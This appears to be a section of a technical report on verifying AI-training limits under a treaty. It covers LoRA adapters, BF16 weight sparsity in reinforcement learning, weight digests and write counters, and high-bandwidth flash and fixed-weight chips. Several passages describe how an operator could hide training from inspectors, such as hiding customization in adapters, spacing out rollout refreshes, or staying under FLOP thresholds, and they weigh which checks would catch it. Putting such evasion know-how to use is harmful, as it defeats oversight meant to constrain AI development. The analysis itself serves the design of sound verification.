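Gradient accumulation, larger batches and local updates affect how often a chip writes its weights, but they still train all of them. Two other common kinds of training are exceptions to the usual description of training as rewriting every parameter. Adapter training leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Reinforcement learning usually trains all the weights, but its updates are so small that most of the 16-bit numbers the chips compute with stay the same from one step to the next. Developers use both mainly for fine-tuning, the further training of a pre-trained model.

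### How an adapter leaves the base weights alone

The most common adapter method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. As *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes it, the operator freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. The layer then computes with

W + BA

If W has d rows and d columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than d. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can adjust every entry of W, but not independently.

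Suppose W has 8,192 rows and columns, the width assumed earlier for Apertus 70B, and so contains 67 million weights. At rank 16, A and B contain 131,072 numbers each, so the adapter trains 0.39 percent as many numbers as W holds. In general, the share is 2r/d for rank r and width d. The table applies this share to a whole 70-billion-parameter model, as if every matrix were square and 8,192 wide. The last column assumes 18 bytes per trained parameter and leaves out activations. The adapter rows also leave out the 140 GB for the frozen weights.

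| Rank | Share trained | Parameters trained | Memory for training them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.14 billion | 2.5 GB |
| 16 | 0.4% | 0.27 billion | 4.9 GB |
| 64 | 1.6% | 1.1 billion | 20 GB |
| 256 | 6.3% | 4.4 billion | 79 GB |
| No adapter, all weights trained | 100% | 70 billion | 1,260 GB |

The chip reads W in both the forward and the backward pass but never computes a gradient for it, and the optimizer writes only to A and B. A digest of the base weights therefore stays the same throughout the run, and a write counter on that region stays at zero. With no gradients to store for W, the gradient buffer shrinks from 280 GB for the whole Apertus model to about 1.1 GB at rank 16.

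A digest of A and B would reveal the training, but ordinary services also load and swap adapters, so an unfamiliar adapter doesn't show that the chip trained it. A loaded adapter stays fixed until the operator replaces it, while an adapter in training changes at every step. If the inspector knows where the adapter is, two digests taken a few minutes apart would usually distinguish the two. Otherwise the inspector would have to rely on outside measurements, and small adapter updates mixed with inference were the hardest training to detect in both power and telemetry experiments.

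### When adapters match full fine-tuning

How much this helps an operator depends on what an adapter can learn. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews the main comparisons. The original LoRA paper from 2022 reported that ranks of 1 to 8 matched or beat full fine-tuning on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later results were less favorable. LoRA scored about 2 points lower on average than full fine-tuning across more than 100 tasks with a small language model. On code and mathematics with Llama-2-7B, ranks of 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning in both instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good answers, and continued pre-training. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning.

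A likely reason, according to the same research, is that an adapter would have needed 10 to 100 times the usual rank to capture 90 percent of the variation in the weight changes from full fine-tuning. The choice of layers also matters. On another 7-billion-parameter model, adapters on every linear layer matched full fine-tuning, while adapters on only two of the attention matrices performed worse.

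Some claims of equal performance rest on weak tests. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a finding that early comparisons often used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to report its score, and rarely tested for statistical significance. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found no distinguishable difference in results between training a whole image model and training 0.26 percent as many parameters. But the experiment had only three runs per method, and the uncertainty was about three times as large as the measured difference, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gap.

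*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that in instruction tuning, LoRA keeps a model closer to what it learned in pre-training, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely. An operator would therefore find LoRA more useful for adjusting a model without damaging it than for teaching it a lot.

Reinforcement learning seems to suit adapters well. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, quote a 2025 post in which John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines argue that "RL requires very low capacity" because each attempt at a task gives the model only about one bit of information, which a small adapter has room to store.

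An operator can therefore use adapters to hide the customization of an existing model, but they are a poor way to hide pre-training. The operator might try to get around this limit by repeatedly merging a finished adapter into the base weights and starting a new one. ReLoRA, which *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites, builds up larger changes from a series of low-rank updates. But each merge would change the base weights, so digests taken before and after it would differ, even if merges were days apart.

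A treaty that sets its limit in FLOP might not cover most adapter runs. Adapter training takes about 4 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of 6, because the backward pass skips the gradient of the frozen weights. A 70-billion-parameter model would have to process about 36 billion tokens to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires approval.

### Servers that generate rollouts

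In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing rollouts is the same work as serving users, so most systems use inference software for it. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites inference software running up to 12 times as fast as general training software.

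The trainer and the rollout servers can take turns on the same chips or run on separate ones. One test in *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 64 H100s for training and another 64 for rollouts. The rollout chips never performed a backward pass or an optimizer step, so by Kimpson's definition they were not training, although the run could not have continued without them.

A rollout server processes prompts, decodes answers and extends a KV cache, as any serving chip does, but it also keeps receiving new weights from the trainer. Published systems refresh their weights far more often than commercial services, for which Legtchenko and colleagues considered intervals of hours or more typical. *AREAL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built to move new weights from trainer to server. Its reported overheads imply training steps of about 12 seconds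 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 45 seconds for one with 30 billion, not counting the transfer.

| System | Size of model | Rollout weights refreshed |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 8 and 30 billion | After each training step, so roughly every 15 to 60 seconds with the transfer |
| Gao and Gao | Up to 4 billion | After each optimizer step, every 31 to 130 seconds |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | About every 6 minutes, after up to 8 steps |

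To avoid attention, an operator could refresh the weights less often, but the rollouts would then come from an outdated model. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommendation that rollouts lag the trainer by no more than eight steps. At Gao and Gao's pace, eight steps take between 4 and 17 minutes. Larger models may take longer per step, but the refreshes would still be hard to hide among daily version changes. At one refresh every six minutes, a server would load 240 versions of its model a day, far more than an operator could plausibly register as separate products.

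The servers can also be far from the trainer. Miahi and Belilovsky deployed their system with rollout servers that anonymous volunteers ran over the public internet. An inspector at one of these sites would have found an ordinary inference machine downloading about 108 MB every six minutes, an average of 2.4 megabits per second. The full model takes 14 GB, but the downloads could be much smaller because few of the stored weights had changed.

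### Why small updates disappear in BF16

Most developers compute with weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits that follow the leading one. Seven bits give 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. If |w| lies between 2^e and 2^(e+1), then

gap between neighboring values = 2^(e−7)

The gap between adjacent BF16 values grows with the size of the number, from 0.0078 near 1 to 0.0625 near 8. Conversion to BF16 normally rounds to the nearest value. If a stored weight w starts exactly on a BF16 value, an update smaller than half a gap rounds back to the same number. Half a gap is at most |w|/256.

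Miahi and Belilovsky give the example of a weight of 0.01 trained with a learning rate of 0.000003. Adam divides each averaged gradient by its typical size, so one update usually moves a weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. The threshold |w|/256 is about 0.00004 for this weight, so its BF16 value changes only after about 13 updates in the same direction.

The rule of thumb slightly overstates the number. Since 0.01 lies between 2⁻⁷ and 2⁻⁶, the exact gap between neighboring BF16 values is 2⁻¹⁴, and half of it is 0.0000305. A weight that starts on the nearest BF16 value would cross the boundary at the eleventh step.

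If the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy, that copy can record all of the first ten updates, and the BF16 copy changes once the master copy has moved far enough. Without a master copy, each update rounds away before the next one arrives, and the weight may never move. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) describes this problem in models that control robots, where more updates are lost as the learning rate falls. A chip losing updates this way still writes to its weights at every step, but mostly rewrites the values already there.

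After the first crossing, the next boundary is a full gap away, so the weight in the example would change its BF16 value about once every 20 steps if its master copy kept moving in the same direction. Real updates often reverse direction and partly cancel. Gao and Gao calculate that a typical weight takes 50 to 200 steps to cross a boundary at a learning rate of one millionth.

### How few values change

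Miahi and Belilovsky wanted to find out how much data their communication methods, called PULSE, would need to send. They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 400 steps and compared the BF16 weights bit by bit after each step. About 99 percent of the values did not change from one step to the next, even though about 99 percent of the gradients were nonzero. In a separate test with 32-bit master weights, over 99.4 percent of the BF16 values stayed the same at each step.

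Hu and colleagues measured changes to the BF16 weights and the 32-bit master weights of a 30-billion-parameter model under five kinds of reinforcement learning. Between 0.60 and 0.70 percent of the BF16 values changed at an update, compared with more than 99.4 percent of the master weights. The optimizer had therefore adjusted nearly every parameter, but most of the adjustments were lost in rounding to BF16 and did not reach the rollout servers. At least 98 percent of BF16 values also stayed the same in the other models they tested, which had up to 671 billion parameters.

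In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) call the effect "weight sticking". They compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format. FP16 uses ten bits for the digits, so the gap between adjacent values is one-eighth as wide. After the first four optimizer steps, 1.16 percent of the BF16 weights and 9.21 percent of the FP16 weights had changed.

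| Measurement | BF16 values changed |
|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky, with 32-bit master weights | Under 0.6% per step |
| Hu and colleagues, five varieties of reinforcement learning | 0.60–0.70% per update |
| Peng and colleagues, four sets of tasks | Under 2% between versions |
| Nazemi and colleagues, first optimizer step | 0.58% |
| Gao and Gao, rounding to nearest | 0.4–0.5% per step |
| Gao and Gao, stochastic rounding | 2–15% per step |

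The results agree well given that the experiments used different models and software, though most of them trained models on mathematics, code or logic. The last row shows how much the results depend on the rounding rule. Stochastic rounding randomly picks one of the two neighboring BF16 values, favoring the closer one, so that small updates are preserved on average. For example, a weight a tenth of the way from one value to the next rounds up one time in ten on average.

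Developers have reason to adopt stochastic rounding because rounding to nearest leaves the rollout servers with an outdated model. Gao and Gao estimate a lag of 50 to 150 steps. Their method combines stochastic rounding or a similar rule with a change to how the trainer computes its loss. It improved final accuracy by an average of 6.1 points in 25 matched pairs of runs. Nazemi and colleagues also found faster learning with stochastic rounding. If the practice spreads, a typical refresh will change several times as many values as it does now. Some values would change even if training had stopped, because converting the same master weights again gives a different random result.

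### What digests and counters would register

A digest of the weights would reveal even a small update, because a single changed bit is enough to change the digest. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the 0.61 percent of values that change is about 180 million numbers. Hashing the weights at every update is also practical. The system that Miahi and Belilovsky deployed includes a collision-resistant checksum of the full weights in each update, and each server recomputes it before accepting the new version. A verifier who trusted the software could ask for a log of those checksums.

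Spot checks also work if each sample is large enough. Gan and Ghodsi hash blocks of 8,192 bytes, each of which holds 4,096 BF16 values. If the changes were spread evenly, an update would change about 25 values per block, so almost every block would contain a change. Hashing only 128 bytes would cover 64 values and miss the update about two times in three. The changes are not perfectly even, but they are widespread. Hu and colleagues found at least one changed value in more than 94 percent of the model's tensors.

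A write counter's reading depends on how the system installs the new weights. On the trainer, Hu and colleagues' software converts the master weights to BF16 after each step and overwrites the entire working copy with them, so a counter would record a write to every weight even though fewer than 1 percent of the values change. A rollout server that receives a complete new model also overwrites every weight, which means writing 60 GB for 30 billion parameters.

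SparseRL-Sync and AReaL-DTE instead send only the changed values and their positions, and the server writes them directly into the weights it is using. The changed values total only 0.37 GB, but memory traffic moves in 32-byte sectors that each hold 16 BF16 values. If the changes were spread evenly, an update would touch 9.4 percent of the sectors, and a counter of sector writes would show about 5.6 GB. A counter that recorded only whether the server had written to each 2 MB page would give almost the same reading as for a full reload, because about 6,400 of the roughly one million values in each page would change.

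Operators already have commercial reasons to install weights this way. Within one cluster, Peng and colleagues updated a 30-billion-parameter model in about 12 seconds, compared with 83 to 89 seconds for software that sent the full model. Over a slow link of 0.1 gigabits per second, the update took 8 or 9 minutes instead of nearly two and a half hours. An inspector should therefore expect sparse writes from honest developers as well.

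A threshold on the share of changed values would be a mistake, though an inspector might want one to filter out memory faults. If an alarm required half the weights to differ between two snapshots, no single update in these experiments would have come close to triggering it. Even a whole training run could stay below the threshold. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 percent of parameters between much more widely spaced checkpoints. Counting changed blocks would work much better, since even a sparse update alters nearly all of them.

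The share of changed values can still help an inspector explain a change they have already noticed. An unrelated new model would differ from the old one almost everywhere. If more than 99 percent of the values are the same and the changed ones are scattered through every layer, one version almost certainly came from the other by a small adjustment. A merged adapter could also leave many values unchanged, but a series of such differences a few minutes apart would be hard to explain except as training somewhere. Calculating the share requires the saved weights from Shavit's snapshots, not just their digests.

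Reinforcement learning with an adapter would be harder to spot, because the trainer can send only A and B to the servers. Hu and colleagues note that nearly all of an adapter's values change at each update, so they send it whole. The base weights would pass every check, and perhaps half a gigabyte of memory would be rewritten every few minutes, much as on a server that rotates its customers' adapters. Registering adapters by digest would help distinguish the two, since a server that rotates adapters reloads the same ones, while a training run produces a new version each time.

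### Higher learning rates in pre-training

The sparsity probably does not last at the learning rates developers use for most of pre-training, which Miahi and Belilovsky put at 100 to 1,000 times the one-millionth typical of reinforcement learning. Their threshold implies that a single update of normal size can change a BF16 weight only if the weight is smaller than about 256 times the learning rate. Comparing that limit with the weight sizes they report for five finished models gives a rough estimate of the sparsity at pre-training rates.

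| Learning rate | Largest weight that one update can usually change | Share of weights below that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00026 | Under 5% |
| 0.000003 | 0.00077 | 2–5% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0026 | Between 5% and 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | Over 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | Over 95% |

These shares are probably too high, because updates that reverse direction are smaller than the learning rate suggests. The estimate in the second row is 2 to 5 percent, but the measured share was about 1 percent. Weights early in pre-training may also differ in size from those of a finished model. Even so, a typical weight of 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.0001 needs only about a third of a normal update to cross a boundary, so a large share of the stored values should change at every step.

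Fewer stored values change at the beginning and end of a run, when developers use lower learning rates. Miahi and Belilovsky raised the learning rate from zero over the first 20 steps, and almost no BF16 values changed at the start. If the rate falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001 at the end of a run, the estimated share of weights that change drops from more than half to less than 5 percent. The chip would still write all its working weights at each step, and a digest would still change.

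## Memory that cannot be rewritten often

A treaty could require operators to serve models on hardware that can rewrite its weights only rarely, or never. This would be an alternative to monitoring weight writes. Memory makers and chip designers are developing two kinds of such hardware to make serving cheaper, not to enforce treaties. The idea that either kind could help enforce one is an inference from their engineering work.

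### How high-bandwidth flash works

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) is built like HBM, but its stacked dies are NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, instead of DRAM. *SlipStream* (Saxena, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) compares HBF and HBM for a package with five stacks of each.

| | HBM | HBF |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per stack | 16 GB | 256 GB |
| Read bandwidth, whole package | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
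| Delay before data arrive | About 1 microsecond | About 20 microseconds |
| Sustained write bandwidth, whole package | 2 TB/s | About 1 GB/s |
| Endurance | At least 10¹⁵ accesses | 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites |

The sixteenfold gain in capacity depends on which HBM is used for comparison. The first public specification for HBF allows up to 512 GB per stack, eight times the 64 GB that Hu and colleagues give for HBM4, the newest HBM, in their paper on the HBFSim simulator.

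*FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) describes how flash memory wears out. Writing a 4 KB page forces charge into the page's cells, which takes about 50 microseconds. Flash can't overwrite a page that already holds data without first erasing the whole block of about 1,000 pages, which takes about 3 milliseconds. Each round of writing and erasing damages the cells slightly.

A serving chip writes its weights once and then reads them for every token, so designers put the weights in flash and keep everything that changes in other memory. The designs by Saxena and colleagues and by Oliveira and colleagues both keep the KV cache and activations in HBM. In *HyPAIC*, Ha, Rhee and colleagues (2026) at the memory maker SK hynix design a desktop machine that keeps this data in ordinary DRAM. They argue that high-bandwidth flash (HBF) suits mixture-of-experts models with few users at a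 time, because reading an entire 576 GB stack at 1 TB per second would take 0.58 seconds. Doing this for every token would limit a chip to fewer than two tokens per second.

### How fast training would wear it out

Flash would wear out quickly if training rewrote every cell at each optimizer step. The first Apertus 70B run would have taken a step about every six seconds if its chips had run at full speed. At that rate, a cell that survives 10,000 rewrites would last about 17 hours, and one that survives 100,000 would last about 7 days. The table applies this calculation to other intervals.

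| Time between full rewrites | Example | Life at 10,000 rewrites | Life at 100,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Intensive case for model updates | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 6 seconds | Apertus 70B training step | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 6 minutes | New weights for a rollout server | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 1 hour | Conservative case for model updates | 14 months | 11 years |

The first and last examples come from Legtchenko and colleagues, who estimated how much endurance a serving memory needs over five years. Hourly updates add up to about 44,000 writes, and updates every second to about 158 million. Flash might withstand hourly updates, depending on the quality of its cells, but updating every second would take at least 1,500 times as many writes as it can endure.

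Legtchenko and colleagues reject even the most durable kind of flash, which stores one bit per cell, partly because it also falls short on speed and energy. The designers of HBF are more optimistic because they keep the KV cache out of flash and expect operators to change models rarely. Flash cells may also become more durable. Tom's Hardware reports that the memory maker Kioxia's new XL-Flash, which is meant for solid-state drives, can be rewritten 150,000 to 250,000 times.

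A memory that could survive only 44,000 rewrites would be close to ideal for a verifier. It would allow hourly model changes for five years but would fail before the end of the later Apertus run, which took about 120,000 steps. A memory built for an update every second would survive more than 100 runs of 890,000 steps, the length of the first Apertus run. The new kind of memory that Legtchenko and colleagues propose is meant to have better endurance, so it could be too durable to restrict training.

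### Spare capacity spreads the wear

These lifetimes assume that the weights fill the flash, or that the memory keeps reusing the same cells. The controllers in solid-state drives avoid this by directing each new write to less worn cells, a practice called wear leveling. With perfect wear leveling,

updates before failure = N × C / w

where N is the number of rewrites a cell endures, C the capacity of the flash and w the bytes of weights written per update. An Apertus chip holds only 4.4 GB of weights, so a 512 GB stack has room for 116 copies. Even at 10,000 rewrites per cell, the stack would last for about 1.16 million updates, more than the first Apertus run needed.

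The table below shows how long one 512 GB stack would last under each of the three training jobs compared earlier, counting only writes to the working weights.

| Training job | Weight writes per second | Life at 10,000 rewrites | Life at 100,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 0.37 GB | 5 months | 4.4 years |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 5.3 GB | 11 days | 16 weeks |
| Llama-3.1-8B test on one chip | 123 GB | Too fast to write | Too fast to write |

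Based on Oliveira and colleagues' timings, a stack of this size could write about 40 GB per second if every part of it worked at once, so a full rewrite would take about 14 seconds. The small Llama test would need three times that speed. The 70-billion-parameter run would stay within the sustained write bandwidth of 1 GB per second that Saxena and colleagues list. At that rate, the flash in their package would last three years. Limited endurance therefore does less to stop the large runs a treaty would restrict than to stop small-batch training.

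A controller could remove this advantage by blocking the writes. Oliveira and colleagues assume that weights never change during serving, so their controller omits the machinery that solid-state drives need for arbitrary writes, including wear leveling. The controller would still have to allow new models to be loaded occasionally, so an operator could present each optimizer step as a new model. If the controller allowed only one load per hour, 120,000 steps would take almost 14 years. But this limit would work only if the operator couldn't alter the firmware or circuits that enforce it, and a trusted write counter has the same requirement.

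Rollout servers in reinforcement learning would gain little from receiving only the changed weights, because nearly every page would still need rewriting. A 4 KB page holds 2,048 weights at 16 bits, and about 12 of them change in a typical update.

### Serving also causes wear

Reading flash slightly disturbs nearby cells. To prevent errors, the controller has to copy a block to fresh cells and erase the old one after roughly 100,000 to 1 million reads, according to Oliveira and colleagues. If each page read counts toward that total, and a chip constantly reads a 512 GB stack at 2 TB per second, the controller would have to rewrite each block every 27 seconds to 4.5 minutes. At that rate, serving alone would use up 100,000 rewrites in one to ten months.

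That would be a short life for an expensive component, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to find more durable cells or reading methods that cause less wear. More durable cells would also withstand more training.

Because of these maintenance writes, wear alone is poor evidence of training. The writes put back the same data, as DRAM refresh does, so they would not change a digest of the weights. An inspector could also compare each block's erasures with its reads. Oliveira and colleagues' controller already counts the reads of each block, and adding a 32-bit erasure counter for each of the stack's 131,000 blocks would take about half a megabyte. If the controller had erased a block far more often than its reads could explain, the block would probably have received new data.

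### Ordinary memory in the same package

An operator could train in HBM instead of flash. The package still includes HBM for the KV cache and activations, and HBM has no practical limit on writes. A cell that endures 10¹⁵ writes would last 190 million years at one write every six seconds.

At 18 bytes per parameter for mixed-precision training with Adam, and before counting activations, the HBM in various packages could hold the following.

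| HBM in the package | Example | Parameters that fit in training |
|---|---|---|
| 36 GB | One large stack of current HBM | 2.0 billion |
| 80 GB | The package that Saxena and colleagues simulate | 4.4 billion |
| 192 GB | The B200, a recent Nvidia chip | 10.7 billion |
| 320 GB | Five stacks of HBM4 | 17.8 billion |

Chips can also pool their memory. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,260 GB before activations, which would just fit in 16 packages with 80 GB each. Splitting the model among 32 packages, as in the Apertus run, would leave about half of each package's HBM free for activations, and the chips would never have to write to flash.

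HBF would even make adapter training easier, because the operator could store the frozen base model in flash and keep the HBM for the adapter. The 1.28 TB of flash in Saxena and colleagues' package could hold a 640-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Training a rank-64 adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 20 GB of HBM, leaving 60 GB for activations.

A treaty could limit the amount of HBM in each package, but this would restrict serving too. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier serving example, each gigabyte can hold either the KV cache for about 3,000 tokens or the training state for 56 million parameters. A package with 8 GB could serve one user with a context of 24,000 tokens, or train a model with 440 million parameters. Such a model is tiny by current standards, but 158 packages together could hold the training state for 70 billion parameters. A memory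 limit would therefore work only alongside a limit on the speed of the links between chips.

### Chips with fixed weights

A chip can also have its weights built into its circuits, so that nobody can rewrite them at all. Taalas, a Toronto startup, announced such a chip in February 2026. Its first product, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B and is available through a public chatbot and an inference service.

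Taalas's chip stores the model's weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are set during manufacturing. According to aicentral's *Hardwired*, the chip also has SRAM, a fast rewritable memory, for the KV cache and adapters. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens per second per user, but nobody had published an independent test when *Hardwired* came out. kaitchup, a contractor for Taalas, confirms in *Taalas HC1* that the chip works but says that storing the weights at only 3 to 6 bits clearly reduces the model's quality.

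A new model requires a new chip. According to etn.se's *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda*, only some of the metal layers change, and Taalas and its manufacturer, TSMC, need about two months to produce the new chip. Chip size also limits the size of the model. The HC1 is about as large as a single chip can be and holds 8 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need 125 chips at the same density.

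An inspector would need to establish only once which model the factory had built into a chip like this, because the operator could not write new weights to it later. The fixed model is a serious commercial drawback because better models appear every few months. It would matter much less under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, because people would mostly keep using existing models.

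The SRAM leaves some room for training. An operator could load an adapter trained elsewhere or try to train one on the chip. The usual training method would require a backward pass through the fixed weights, and a chip designed only for serving doesn't need circuits for this. Generating rollouts would be more practical. If a reinforcement learning run trains only an adapter, the trainer can send each new version to the fixed-weight chips, which would generate the rollouts very quickly.

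### What operators could buy in late 2026

HBF is not yet available for data centers. Sandisk and SK hynix published the first specification in August 2026 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Google and the chip company Tenstorrent helped develop it, but TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash* notes that Nvidia was not among the named participants. Schilling (2026) reports in *Sandisk HBF* that Sandisk has finished designing its first HBF die, has sent it for manufacture, and plans to give customers samples from 2027.

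Production could take longer. Sandisk has no wafer factory of its own and depends on a joint venture with Kioxia, which has stayed out of the HBF consortium and favors a different design, according to ServerNews' *SanDisk сделала ставку на HBF, но выпускать её пока негде*. Hu and colleagues add that Micron, another large memory maker, expects HBF to be worse than existing memory because of flash's weaknesses. The endurance and speed figures are estimates until real parts exist.

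Fixed-weight chips are further along because a working one exists, but they are not yet commercially proven. AMD announced on August 6, 2026, that it would buy Taalas, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete the deal in the fourth quarter if regulators approved it.

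Neither technology changes the chips that operators already own, which have ordinary HBM and can both train and serve models. A government that wanted to rely on hardware limits would have to make operators move their serving to new chips, and would still have to monitor or remove the old ones.
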